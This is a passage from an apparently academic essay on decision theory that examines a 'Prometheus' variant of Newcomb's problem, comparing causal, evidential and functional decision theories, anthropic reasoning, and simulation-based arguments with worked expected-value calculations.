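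Yudkowsky and Soares also apply two supporting arguments to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. First, CDT and EDT agents who knew about the problem in advance would bind themselves to take one box, and they argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had. They add that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would stop using CDT in future problems, which counts against the theory. Second, a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, yet an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether Box B is full, and one of HonoreDB's readers recommended covering the box before looking.

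Neither argument carries over easily to Prometheus. People could not have committed themselves before he made his selection, because they did not yet exist, and they cannot avoid learning that they exist now. One reader who favoured taking a single box had to rely on a hypothetical commitment, arguing that a consistent agent would leave Box A behind because it would have committed itself to doing so before its existence was determined, had it been able to. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the other two arguments get their force from the argument from utility. In the Prometheus case, that argument has to support taking a single box without help from the other two.

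### Fair and unfair problems

The argument from utility should be limited to fair problems, because one can design a problem to reward any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Agents who use it do very well if a predictor rewards only them. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for how they reach decisions. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor responds only to the act she expects. The Prometheus problem is fair too, because Prometheus wants people who will take only Box B, and nothing in the story suggests that he cares how they reach that decision.

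Schwarz tests this defence with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but the demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she worked out that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem. People who would two-box in the original then typically leave with $1,001,000, and people who would one-box leave with $1,000. Schwarz considers the new problem no less fair than the original, and nobody knows which of the two they are more likely to meet.

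In Newcomb's Revenge, though, the money depends on what the agent would do in another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for FDT only where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz had already criticised that condition in his 2018 essay. A causal decision theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box. So only someone who already accepts FDT's account of dependence will agree that the condition picks out the problems on which FDT does well.

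One of Schwarz's readers argued that the matter is settled by how often each kind of case occurs. People often decide whether to trust each other by judging character, which is a kind of Newcomb's problem, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who believes FDT. A defender of FDT objected that such a world is possible for every theory, so it is not evidence against any of them. The defender seems right about that example, but Prometheus is a harder case because the two sides disagree about who did well.

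### Keeping score

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares measure success in several ways without distinguishing them. Sometimes they mean the utility an agent collects over its lifetime, sometimes the average utility it would get if the same problem were repeated, and sometimes the utility it would get in other possible worlds. These measures give different results when Prometheus decides who will exist.

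HonoreDB gives no figure for Prometheus's accuracy. The sums below use invented figures for illustration. They assume that he is right 90% of the time, that existence is worth V dollars and non-existence 0, and that he has 2,000 blueprints, half for people who will take one box and half for people who will take both.

| | People who take one box | People who take both |
|---|---|---|
| Money for each person who exists | $100 | $200 |
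| Blueprints used, out of 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Money for the whole group | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Money per blueprint | $90 | $20 |
| Ex ante value, including existence | 0.9 × (V + $100) | 0.1 × (V + $200) |

Someone who evaluates the policies given that the person exists will use the top row and take both boxes, while someone who evaluates them ex ante will use the bottom row. If V is 0, one-boxing is worth $90 ex ante and two-boxing is worth $20. The two policies are equally good when 0.9V + 90 = 0.1V + 20, which gives V = −$87.50. One-boxing is therefore better ex ante unless the person thinks that existing, before any money changes hands, is worse than never existing by more than $87.50.

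The ex ante score favours one box even for a person for whom V is 0, who might expect to be indifferent to Prometheus's selection, because it counts each unused blueprint as a player who received nothing. If the average leaves out the unused blueprints, two-boxing wins by $200 to $100 whatever the value of V, since V then appears equally on both sides.

The Prometheus problem reverses the familiar argument that two-boxers leave Newcomb's problem poorer than one-boxers. As Aris Katsaris, one of HonoreDB's readers, pointed out, Prometheus creates fewer two-boxers, but each leaves with twice as much money. Another reader observed that we cannot meet the two-boxers who never existed. In the hitchhiker problem, Yudkowsky and Soares can point to agents who died in the desert because they would not have paid. The agents Prometheus rejects are never created, and it is not obvious that anything bad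 has happened to anyone.

Schwarz would use the top row. When a reader of his 2018 essay argued that FDT agents do better on average across a population, he agreed that selfish ones often do, but denied that this is the right test. He thinks one should look at how well a theory's followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. He acknowledged that he could not prove his test is better. The reader had also argued that some of Schwarz's cases are logically impossible if the predictor never errs. Schwarz replied that his predictors do err, and so does Prometheus.

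Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, would use the bottom row. He explained that when people say UDT "gets the most utility", they mean that it gets the highest expected value according to the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything. MacAskill thought that this leads to silly choices. Suppose you think you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then taste both and discover the reverse. Your prior seems to favour avocado, but you should obviously have the hummus. Demski replied that UDT uses the prior to score whole policies, and that "have hummus on finding that you prefer it" scores higher than "have avocado regardless". In ordinary cases like this, choosing a policy in advance leads to the same act as learning from observations. The two methods differ only where something else depends on how the agent would respond to an observation,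 as it does with Prometheus.

Demski also holds, contrary to Schwarz's test, that nobody should pose a decision problem without a definite idea of how agents come to face it. He calls this the problem's construction, and it supplies the probabilities for the score. HonoreDB's story includes a construction, since Omega describes the selection before asking for a choice. Demski counts the selection as part of the problem, while Schwarz treats it as only the problem's history. They know the same facts about Prometheus, and no further fact about him would settle which of them is right.

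Even someone who adopts UDT has to decide whose outcomes count. One of HonoreDB's readers argued that UDT supports taking both boxes, because it should maximise what an agent's copies receive in all the worlds where they face the decision, and a copy that Prometheus never made faces no decision. The reader later had doubts about this version of UDT, partly because it seemed to support taking both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem as well. Dai's own formulation isn't limited to worlds where copies face the decision, so a world without the agent gets whatever value the program's preferences give it.

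### The value of having existed

The ex ante sum gives non-existence a value of 0 and compares it with V, as if both were possible outcomes for the same person. HonoreDB anticipates doubt from readers who would prefer not to cease existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. HonoreDB thinks this distinction is probably useful, but still rates the universe more highly for having HonoreDB in it, and suspects that most people feel the same about themselves.

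The distinction matters more than this concession suggests, because someone who dies loses a life they had, whereas nobody loses anything when Prometheus files a blueprint away. So V is best understood as a preference about what the world should contain, and people may reasonably differ over it. One reader thought the universe was no better for containing them, but said this hardly mattered because it contained them anyway. Another suggested that an impartial being would not mind never having existed, since someone else would presumably be alive and happy instead.

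That last suggestion can reverse the ex ante result. Suppose that Prometheus has a fixed number of places to fill, that he replaces each blueprint he rejects with one for a person who will take one box, and that every life has the same value, V. If the policy is to take one box, whoever fills the place gets V + $100. If the policy is to take both, there is a 10% chance that the place goes to someone who gets V + $200 and a 90% chance that it goes to someone who gets V + $100, for an average of V + $110. An impartial scorer would then prefer two-boxing by $10, even when judging from before the creation.

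Other readers applied the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe continually splits into branches. Perhaps Prometheus created the two-boxer in a few branches and the one-boxer in most. People in any branch already know they exist there, so the choice can only affect how many branches contain them. On this reading, anyone who leaves $100 behind is paying to exist in more branches. One reader thought this worthwhile for people whose existence serves their goals. Another had no interest in "existing less frequently" or more frequently, and so would have no reason to pay. If many-worlds is true, the other versions of oneself are real, which may make it easier to care about them, but it doesn't settle whether one should.

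A reader of omnizoid's essay proposed that the whole dispute is about caring of this kind. On this account, people who reason like FDT agents value all their copies equally, while people who reason like CDT agents care only about the copy they find themselves to be. The second kind of preference is called *indexical*, because stating it requires a word like "I" or "here". Wei Dai thought this a fair explanation of why many people find UDT counterintuitive. He noted that a UDT agent may value some copies more than others, as long as its values don't change with what it observes. But he denied that the disagreement is merely verbal. Humans do seem to have indexical values, and a CDT agent that had them would want to rewrite itself to drop both those values and CDT.

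Another commenter objected that FDT is not a theory of what to value. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cares nothing for its twin still cooperates because it does better for itself that way. The first reader agreed about the twins but said the point was about cases in which one copy makes itself worse off to benefit others. Prometheus's boxes are an extreme example. The person who leaves $100 behind will never recover it, and the beneficiaries are versions of that person in worlds that may be merely possible.

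### A worse bargain

Following a consistent principle is harder when it means losing more than $100. Katsaris asked HonoreDB's readers to imagine a choice between horrible self-mutilation and a million dollars, where Prometheus creates only people who he believes will mutilate themselves. Katsaris would take the money. He wrote that if Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for every one like him, but that he is concerned about himself.

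Katsaris gives no figures for the value of life or the harm of the injury. Suppose that existing is worth $5 million to the person and that the mutilation would be as bad as losing $4 million. Someone who already exists then chooses between a mutilated life worth $1 million and a life with the money worth $6 million. Ex ante, the policy of self-mutilation scores 0.9999 × $1,000,000 = $999,900. The policy of taking the money scores 0.0001 × $6,000,000 = $600, since Prometheus would almost never create someone who would take it. With a predictor this accurate, mutilation has the higher ex ante score almost whenever a mutilated life is better than none. One reader similarly would obey a creator unless the demand was so horrible that not existing would be better.

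Omnizoid uses a similar case, in which a creator tends to make people who will cut off their own legs, and considers it the most important kind of argument against FDT. Heighn wanted a fuller description of the problem, including a statement that the creator's decision subjunctively depends on the agent's, but given that description he endorsed cutting off the legs. This is the consistent answer for anyone who leaves $100 behind because of the ex ante score, since the two cases differ only in the amounts.

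Prometheus's case differs from that of a driver who rescues people from the desert only if they will cut off a leg on reaching the city. A dying hitchhiker could sensibly wish to be someone who would keep that bargain. The hitchhiker already exists, has a life to lose, and can form the wish before the driver decides. Nobody could have formed the corresponding wish about Prometheus. This difference is some reason to keep a promise to the driver and still disappoint Prometheus, although an agent that goes by the ex ante score alone cannot use it.

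A participant in HonoreDB's discussion who had defended taking both boxes later changed sides on the transparent Newcomb's problem. They came to think that leaving the $1,000 is part of a way of deciding that wins overall, even though the individual decision loses. But they were unsure whether they could do it when they could see the money.

### Adding and averaging over copies

So far each world has contained at most one instance of the person. One of HonoreDB's readers stated the general position that total utilitarians want one box from Prometheus and average utilitarians want two. A total utilitarian adds up the wellbeing of everyone who exists, while an average utilitarian divides that sum by the number of people.

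Suppose Prometheus assesses the same blueprint in 1,000 distant worlds, again with 90% accuracy. If the shared algorithm returns "one box", there will be about 900 instances with V + $100 each. If it returns "both boxes", there will be about 100 with V + $200 each. Adding up the instances' values favours one box whenever V is above −$87.50, as before. Averaging them favours both boxes whatever V is, because the average doesn't depend on how many instances there are.

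Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, examines how much such preferences matter when the number of copies varies. In an "anthropic" problem, an agent has to take into account that it exists, or where it finds itself. Philosophers usually ask what probabilities such an agent should assign. Armstrong instead asks what the agent should do, using only the probabilities that an outsider would accept.

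His main example is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person may buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The copies reason identically, so either all of them buy or none do. If Beauty adds up the gains of all copies, buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

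and she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she averages over the copies, it is worth

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

and she should buy only below £1/2. The coin and the coupon are the same in both calculations. She merely counts the second winner in one and not in the other.

Selfish agents also divide into two groups. The possible occupants are Beauty and Snow White, and if the coin lands heads, each has an even chance of being the one created. A *physically* selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her whether or not she buys. A *psychologically* selfish Beauty cares about whichever identical person exists in that world. The table gives Beauty's gains from buying, with the probability of each world in brackets.

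| Beauty's preferences | Heads, Beauty exists (¼) | Heads, Snow White exists (¼) | Tails, both exist (½) | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up all copies | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
| Averages over copies | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Physically selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Psychologically selfish | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

Armstrong justifies these policies with principles about consistency. If Beauty had existed before the coin toss, she would have wanted to commit her later copies to the policy that best met her preferences. The machine version has no earlier Beauty, so Armstrong adds a principle he calls "irrelevant outside details", under which two problems with the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities should be decided the same way, however the agents got there. The copies should therefore act as they would if an earlier Beauty had made the commitment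 for them. For selfish agents he needs another principle, that problems with the same possible combinations of decisions and the same payoffs should also be decided the same way. He expects causal decision theorists to object that this assumes the copies' choices are correlated.

Strict copies are rare, so Armstrong extends the method to agents that merely resemble each other. He defines a *linking* as a restriction on the decisions that two agents might jointly make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma both believe they will choose alike, they both cooperate, so they do choose alike. If they both believe they will choose differently, they both defect, which makes the belief false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises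 its expected utility on that assumption. Armstrong presents the theory as a special case of UDT and FDT, and claims that it has practical benefits, without arguing that it is the one correct theory.

His results also qualify the claim that average utilitarians want two boxes. If Beauty averages over everybody in a large population, rather than just her copies, the price at which she stops buying rises from £1/2 towards £2/3, because a few extra people barely change the number she divides by. Similarly, suppose that in the Prometheus case a very large number of other people exist, with an average wellbeing worth w dollars. Adding 900 people with V + $100 each then leaves the overall average higher than adding 100 people with V + $200 each, as long as V is above w − $87.50. An average utilitarian may therefore leave the $100 behind when many other people exist, provided that the added lives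 are not much worse than average.

Armstrong's reasoning gives only limited support to the ex ante score for Prometheus. In his case, a coin determines how many copies exist, and the copies' choice does not affect that number. At least one copy exists however the coin lands, so an earlier Beauty could be sure of having someone to plan for, whereas in the Prometheus case there may be nobody. Only the physically selfish Beauty faces anything comparable, since in one of her worlds Snow White is there instead of her. Armstrong counts that world as 0, which is also how an unused blueprint counts in the ex ante sum. In a footnote he connects the case with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a device for judging social arrangements as if one did not know one's own place in them. Armstrong doubts that such a veil can extend to not knowing whether one exists. A person can easily be unsure which of two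 identical rooms they are in, but it is much harder to say what it would be like to be unsure whether they are in any room.

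## The view that the agent does not know which instance it is

People who are certain that they exist can still be unsure which instance they are. Suppose Prometheus finds out what the person made from a blueprint would do as an adult by running a detailed simulation of that adult, including the room, the boxes and Omega's speech. The simulated adult thinks about the problem exactly as a real one would, so someone who faces the boxes cannot tell which of the two they are. If they are the simulated one, Prometheus has not yet decided whether to use the blueprint, and their choice will help to cause his decision. This is ordinary causation forwards in time, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to object to it.

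It also undermines the argument that anyone able to consider the problem has already passed Prometheus's filter, because a simulated adult who has not yet passed can consider it too.

### Inside the predictor's head

The idea comes from attempts to solve Newcomb's problem. In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looked for a way to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. He defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He argued that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

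Aaronson argued that a reliable predictor must be running a simulation of the chooser. In his example, the chooser is irritated by the predictor, remembers a patronising counsellor at summer camp and some hidden candy bars, counts the letters in three of the names and phrases that come to mind, and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. To foresee this choice, the predictor has to foresee the whole train of thought. Aaronson calls the choice "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can predict it can predict everything else about you. You therefore cannot know whether you are the original or the predictor's copy. Pinching yourself won't tell you which you are, because the copy does the same and feels the same pinch.

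A reader named Wolfgang objected that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that you could base the choice on any memory or feeling you liked. Another reader doubted this, since people have limited powers of computation. Wolfgang later added that if the solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew it and accepted it. The readers seem to be right about ordinary choosers. A predictor who is never wrong about anybody, including people who choose by counting letters, probably needs a detailed simulation, but one who is usually right about most people may need much less.

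Neal had a similar idea in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), within a year of the blog post. He works it out in detail in his 2026 paper on Newcomb's problem.

### Neal's calculation

Neal thinks a predictor could reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% only by simulating each participant's thoughts, because a decision may depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks in the middle of a sum. He also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind is conscious because of how it works, not what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation is a conscious being whose thoughts are just like the participant's. The argument does not apply to readers who think a simulation would have no experiences, because they can be sure they are not simulations.

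The simulation must also be unable to discover what it is. Carlsmith explains in *Can you control the past?* that if a sign on the wall identified the simulated room, the simulation could take one box to get the million put in place. The real participant, seeing a different sign, could then take both boxes, and the prediction would be wrong. Neal gives a participant who has no such sign a credence of ½ in being real and ½ in being the simulation. This is a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which instance one is rather than about what the world is like.

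Suppose that both instances want the real participant to receive as much money as possible. If you are the real participant, taking one box costs $1,000, whatever the simulation did earlier. If you are the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in Box B, whatever the real participant does later. Under CDT, one-boxing is therefore better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The usual argument for two-boxing is that it brings $1,000 more in every case. Here it brings $1,000 more in one case and loses $1 million in the other, so the agent has to weigh the two cases by their probabilities.

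EDT also favours one box, by $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. The CDT figure counts only what one instance's choice causes, while the EDT figure also counts what that choice indicates about the other instance. When R is close to 1, the other instance will almost certainly choose the same, so the EDT figure is about twice the CDT figure. If both take one box when they would otherwise both have taken two, the real participant gains 2 × $499,500 = $999,000. If R is ½, the choice is no evidence about the other instance, and both theories give $499,500.

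Neal uses this result to defend CDT. Many people feel that taking both boxes is foolish when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only a simulation can be that accurate, CDT also recommends taking one box, so their feeling is no evidence against it. He admits that some will say the problem has changed, since participants in Newcomb's problem are supposed to know that the boxes are already full or empty. He replies that, on this stricter reading, a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

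Such a simulation may be impossible to build. Quantum mechanics rules out copying a brain's exact physical state without disturbing the original. Nobody knows whether a copy of the coarser features would be enough to reproduce a person's thinking. Neal suspects that it would work for many people but would often fail for those whose decisions depend on small details.

### Why the simulation should care

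The calculation works only if the simulation wants the real participant to get the money. When a reader pressed him, Aaronson said that the simulated chooser still aims to maximise the real one's earnings. Without that goal, the simulation has nothing to gain from its choice, since it will probably end soon afterwards. Neal accepts that someone who would not care about the real participant if they were the simulation should decide as if they were real. In that case, CDT again recommends taking both boxes, while EDT recommends taking one.

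He finds this indifference bizarre because the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real participant's, and because the simulation can never be sure that it is not the real participant. In a footnote he doubts that the attitude is even coherent. It requires a person to care about themselves but not about people who resemble them very closely. But people change from minute to minute, so this concern would not extend to the person's own future self either. Selfish concern could then never guide a decision, since every decision is about the future.

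This last argument seems to overlook that my future self will develop out of me as I am now, whereas the real participant does not develop out of the simulation. An egoist can consistently care about the person they will become and not about someone who merely shares their past. Still, many people would probably care about someone who shares their past, and the calculation works for anyone who does.

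Neal also considers a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations and goes by the majority. Let every instance take one box with probability p. The chance that you are a simulation is now ¾, and your choice affects the outcome only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). You are content to randomise when

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000 = 0

The useful solution is p ≈ 0.99983, so each instance takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The majority of the simulations will still almost always take one box, and the real participant occasionally collects the extra $1,000. The expected gain over always taking one box is eight cents. Neal thinks that any gain, however small, refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who necessarily makes one choice. The gain does show that the instances can benefit from acting differently.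 But someone who identifies the agent with its algorithm can say that the algorithm returned a single answer, "one box with probability 0.99983", and that each instance then randomized separately.

### Predictors who only sometimes simulate

A credence of ½ is natural when the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, but other cases are less clear. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she decides at random whether to fill Box B. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills Box B only if the simulation takes just that box. Before the toss, the expected value is $750,000 for a policy of taking one box and $251,000 for a policy of taking both.

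An agent facing the boxes must now divide its credence among three positions: the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the simulation after tails. The problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, and philosophers give the same two answers. "Halfers" note that the agent was going to face the boxes at least once either way, so it learns nothing about the coin from facing them. They keep a credence of ½ in tails and split it evenly between the two tails positions, which leaves ¼ for being the simulation. "Thirders" count the instances the agent should expect, and since the three positions are equally likely to occur, each gets ⅓. Neal considers the arguments for the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty conclusive.

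CDT recommends taking one box on either view, but the amounts differ. The last column multiplies the advantage by the 1.5 instances that the agent should expect to exist.

| | Credence in being the simulation | Advantage of one box under CDT | Advantage × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | ¼ | $249,250 | $373,875 |
| Thirding | ⅓ | $332,667 | $499,000 |

Thirding gives exactly the ex ante difference of $499,000, as it did in Neal's calculation, where two instances at $499,500 each added up to $999,000. CDT adds up what an instance can cause from each position it might occupy. If the instance's credence in each position is proportional to how often that position is expected to occur, the sum rises and falls with the ex ante value of the policy.

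Cooper and colleagues build on a theorem by Piccione and Rubinstein that generalizes this. A policy is *stable* if an agent who expects to follow it, and who judges each act by CDT, has no reason to depart from it. When everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it, every policy with the highest ex ante value is stable for a thirder. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends when the dependence is more complicated. They describe the dependence by a function from the probabilities with which the agent performs each act to the probabilities with which the predictor, twin or other dependant acts. The answer varies with the function's shape.

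| The dependence function | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the probabilities unchanged (exact copies) | Thirding | Every ex ante optimal policy is stable (Theorem 1 and its corollary) |
| Is a polynomial with no negative coefficients | Model it by a fixed number of simulations, then use thirding | The same (Theorem 2) |
| Is continuous | Use better and better simulation models | Some sequence of stable policies approaches the ex ante optimal ones (Corollary 3) |
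| Is differentiable | Use simulations that match only the effect of small changes in policy, or Generalised Generalised Thirding | Every ex ante optimal policy is stable (Theorems 3 and 4) |
| May jump | Any theory that meets two modest conditions | The ex ante optimal policy can be unstable (Theorem 5) |

*Generalised Generalised Thirding* uses no simulations. Ordinary thirding makes the credence in a position proportional to how often that position is expected to occur. The new rule also multiplies this expected frequency by a weight for the dependant in that position, and it specifies how the dependant's behaviour would change if the agent chose a given act "there". Together, the weight and the change must match what actually happens to the dependant when the agent's policy shifts slightly.

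If nobody knows how the 75% predictor makes her predictions, one permitted choice is to give her prediction the same weight as the real agent, so that the agent has a credence of ½ in being the prediction. If the agent is the prediction, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, which is worth $500,000. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by $249,500 in expectation, and counting both positions doubles this to $499,000, the same ex ante difference as before.

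The theorems show only that the best policy is among the stable ones. In the paper's main example, a bank robber called Dorothea must decide whether to testify against her twin, Theodora, who will face the same decision twice and forget the first occasion. Theodora behaves as if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times out of six. Dorothea counts six simulations and herself, so her credence that she is the real Dorothea is 1/7. Three policies are stable for her: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. CDT with thirding permits both the 88% policy, which is the best ex ante, and the 36% policy, which is the worst possible.

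Cooper and colleagues illustrate the jump with a bottle of wine. A demon has poisoned it if she predicted that the agent would drink with any probability above zero. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, no wine 0 and poisoned wine −100, so the best policy is never to drink. An agent who expects to follow this policy could be either the real agent or the prediction. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe and drinking would gain 1. If it is the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink whether or not the wine is poisoned. The agent therefore prefers to drink, so the best policy is unstable.

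No reasonable adjustment of the credences helps. The theorem has two conditions. First, the agent gives some credence to being an exact copy that may exist, and treats its choice in that position as affecting what the copy does. Second, the agent gives no credence to positions that its policy rules out. CDT tests a policy by what a single departure from it would cause, with everything else held fixed. But the demon responds to whether the probability of drinking is zero, and no single departure at one position captures the effect of changing whether it is zero.

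### A Prometheus who simulates perfectly

None of these writers applies the method to Prometheus. The calculation that follows is an original extension of it to his case.

Prometheus simulates the adult that each blueprint would become, including the choice between the boxes. He makes the person only if the simulated adult takes one box. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy assigns to taking one box. The simulation and the real person follow the same policy, but if it leaves the choice to chance, each makes a separate draw. Both instances want things to go well for the real person, for whom existing is worth V dollars, not counting any money they receive. If Prometheus makes nobody, the value is 0. The simulated life takes place whatever the choice, so its value cancels out.

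There is always one simulation, and there is a real person with probability p. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is therefore 1/(1 + p), and their credence in being real is p/(1 + p). For a committed one-boxer, p is 1, so the two are equally likely. For a committed two-boxer, p is 0. Prometheus never makes a real version of them, so they must be the simulation. Someone who is firmly resolved to take both boxes because they think their existence is already settled can conclude from that resolve that Prometheus has not made them yet.

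If you are the simulation, taking one box creates a person who can expect V + $100p + $200(1 − p), or V + $200 − $100p. Taking both boxes creates nobody. If you are real, taking one box costs you $100. The advantage of one box is

[(V + 200 − 100p) − 100p] / (1 + p) = (V + 200 − 200p) / (1 + p)

At p = 1 the advantage of one-boxing equals V/2, so one-boxing is stable when V is above 0. At p = 0 it equals V + 200, so two-boxing is stable when V is below −$200. When V is between −$200 and 0, someone who expects to take one box would prefer to take both, and vice versa. The only stable policy is then to take one box with probability (V + 200)/200, which makes the advantage zero.

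| Value of existing, V | Stable policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Always take one box |
| Between −$200 and 0 | Take one box with probability (V + 200)/200 |
| Below −$200 | Always take both |

Suppose that V is −$100. Always taking one box leads to a life worth −$100 + $100 = $0, and always taking both leads to no life, also worth $0. The stable policy is to take one box half the time. Prometheus then makes the person with probability ½, and half the people he makes take both boxes and have a life worth $100. The ex ante value is ½ × ½ × $100 = $25, the highest of any policy. In general, the ex ante value is p(V + 200 − 100p), and the stable policy maximizes it in every row of the table, as we would expect from the theorem for exact copies.

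Halfers reach the same result outside the middle range, but not within it. Their credence in being real is p/2, and for V = −$100 their stable policy is to take one box about 59% of the time, which has an ex ante value of $24.26. The result in the middle range also depends on the simulation and the person randomizing separately. If Prometheus can foresee even how the person's coin will land, the two always act alike, mixing brings no benefit, and a CDT agent with V between −$200 and 0 has no stable policy. None of this matters for most people, who think their lives are worth having and so have V above 0, which means that by CDT's own principles they should leave the second $100 behind.

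Neal's defence of the simulation's concern is weaker here. In Newcomb's problem, the real participant is already alive and waiting for the money. With Prometheus, no real person exists yet, so a simulation that takes both boxes deprives nobody of anything. A committed two-boxer also knows that it is the simulation, so it cannot care about the real person because it might be that person. V has to represent the simulation's wish that the world should contain a real person like itself. A simulation without that wish is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, and the only stable policy for a CDT agent that would be indifferent in this way is to take both.

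### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith discusses the proposal under the heading "Identity crises are no defense of CDT". He calculates the expected values for an agent who is 99% confident that both its instances will take one box. Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth $995,005 and two-boxing $495,505, again a difference of $499,500. Carlsmith accepts that CDT recommends one-boxing in this case, but denies that this is a general defense of CDT.

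Carlsmith begins with an agent who cares only about its own instance. The simulation expects to be shut down whatever it does, and it does not care what anyone gets from the boxes. If the agent is 99% confident that both instances will take two boxes, one-boxing is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 to it and two-boxing is worth ½ × $11,000 = $5,500. So it takes both boxes, as it would with any other starting probabilities. One could reply, as Neal does, that the simulation should care. Carlsmith answers that this selfishness looks consistent and that the reply is a criticism of the agent's desires. A decision theory is supposed to work for agents with any desires, so a defence of CDT that works only for unselfish agents is incomplete.

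The selfish twins with their whiteboards are a harder case for CDT. A twin may well be unsure which one it is, but either way it gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so under CDT it still defects. Carlsmith adds a version in which one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red one, so each knows which twin it is. He thinks they should still cooperate if their choices are closely enough correlated. Neal would not be troubled by this, at least where the prisoners are human, because he thinks CDT is right to recommend defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The objection therefore works only against people who want both to keep CDT and to cooperate.

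Carlsmith also reports that, after the practice rounds with play money, he would take one box because of what he had learned to expect from each choice, not because he might be a simulation. This is only one person's account of his motives, but it suggests that the simulation argument doesn't explain why one-boxing appeals to so many people. The argument could still be sound even if it isn't what first persuaded anyone.

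### Predictors who do not simulate

Carlsmith's remaining objection matters most for Prometheus. A predictor might rely on the agent's genes or on the behaviour of many similar people, and neither method involves anything that the agent could mistake itself for. If Prometheus only looks for a gene that is common among one-boxers, the person facing the boxes is certainly real, and this view's argument gives them no reason to leave $100 behind. Neal accepts the corresponding result for Newcomb's problem and recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics. Carlsmith would take one box even then, as long as the correlation holds for people in the agent's situation.

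Even a faint suspicion that the predictor works by simulation can be enough to justify taking one box, provided that the participant would care about the outcome if they were the simulation. Neal sets aside the case of mere suspicion, but the required credence is easy to calculate. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better under CDT if the credence in being the simulation is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. With Prometheus, a committed one-boxer whose credence in being the simulation is 1% should go on taking one box if 0.01 × (V + $100) is more than 0.99 × $100, that is, if V is above $9,800. People usually value their lives at far more than that.

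Cooper and colleagues suggest, more boldly, that the agent might identify with the prediction even when nobody runs a simulation. On this view, whether an agent could be a certain thing depends only on how that thing behaves or functions, and a prediction that will match the agent's choice behaves just like the agent. Generalised Generalised Thirding makes this precise and requires only that the prediction depend smoothly on the agent's policy. But an entry in Prometheus's files has no experiences, and a person who can see the boxes has excellent evidence that they are not such an entry. The rule also sets the agent's credences about where it is by how the prediction varies with the agent's policy. CDT ignores that correlation when comparing acts, and a causal decision theorist who finds it irrelevant there has little reason to let it determine these credences.

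## Whether a choice can conflict with what the agent already sees

An FDT agent looking at two full transparent boxes has to think that if it took both, the million would probably not be there. Facing Prometheus's boxes, it has to think that if it took both, it would probably not exist. Most of the debate over whether such thoughts can be true has used Parfit's hitchhiker, where the agent sees a city instead of a million dollars.

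Suppose the driver has predicted that the agent will pay and has taken it out of the desert. The agent is now at a cash machine and could still leave without paying. Nate Soares defends paying in his notes on *Can you control the past?*. He sets the fare at $10,000 and begins with a driver who is never wrong.

### An impossible outcome

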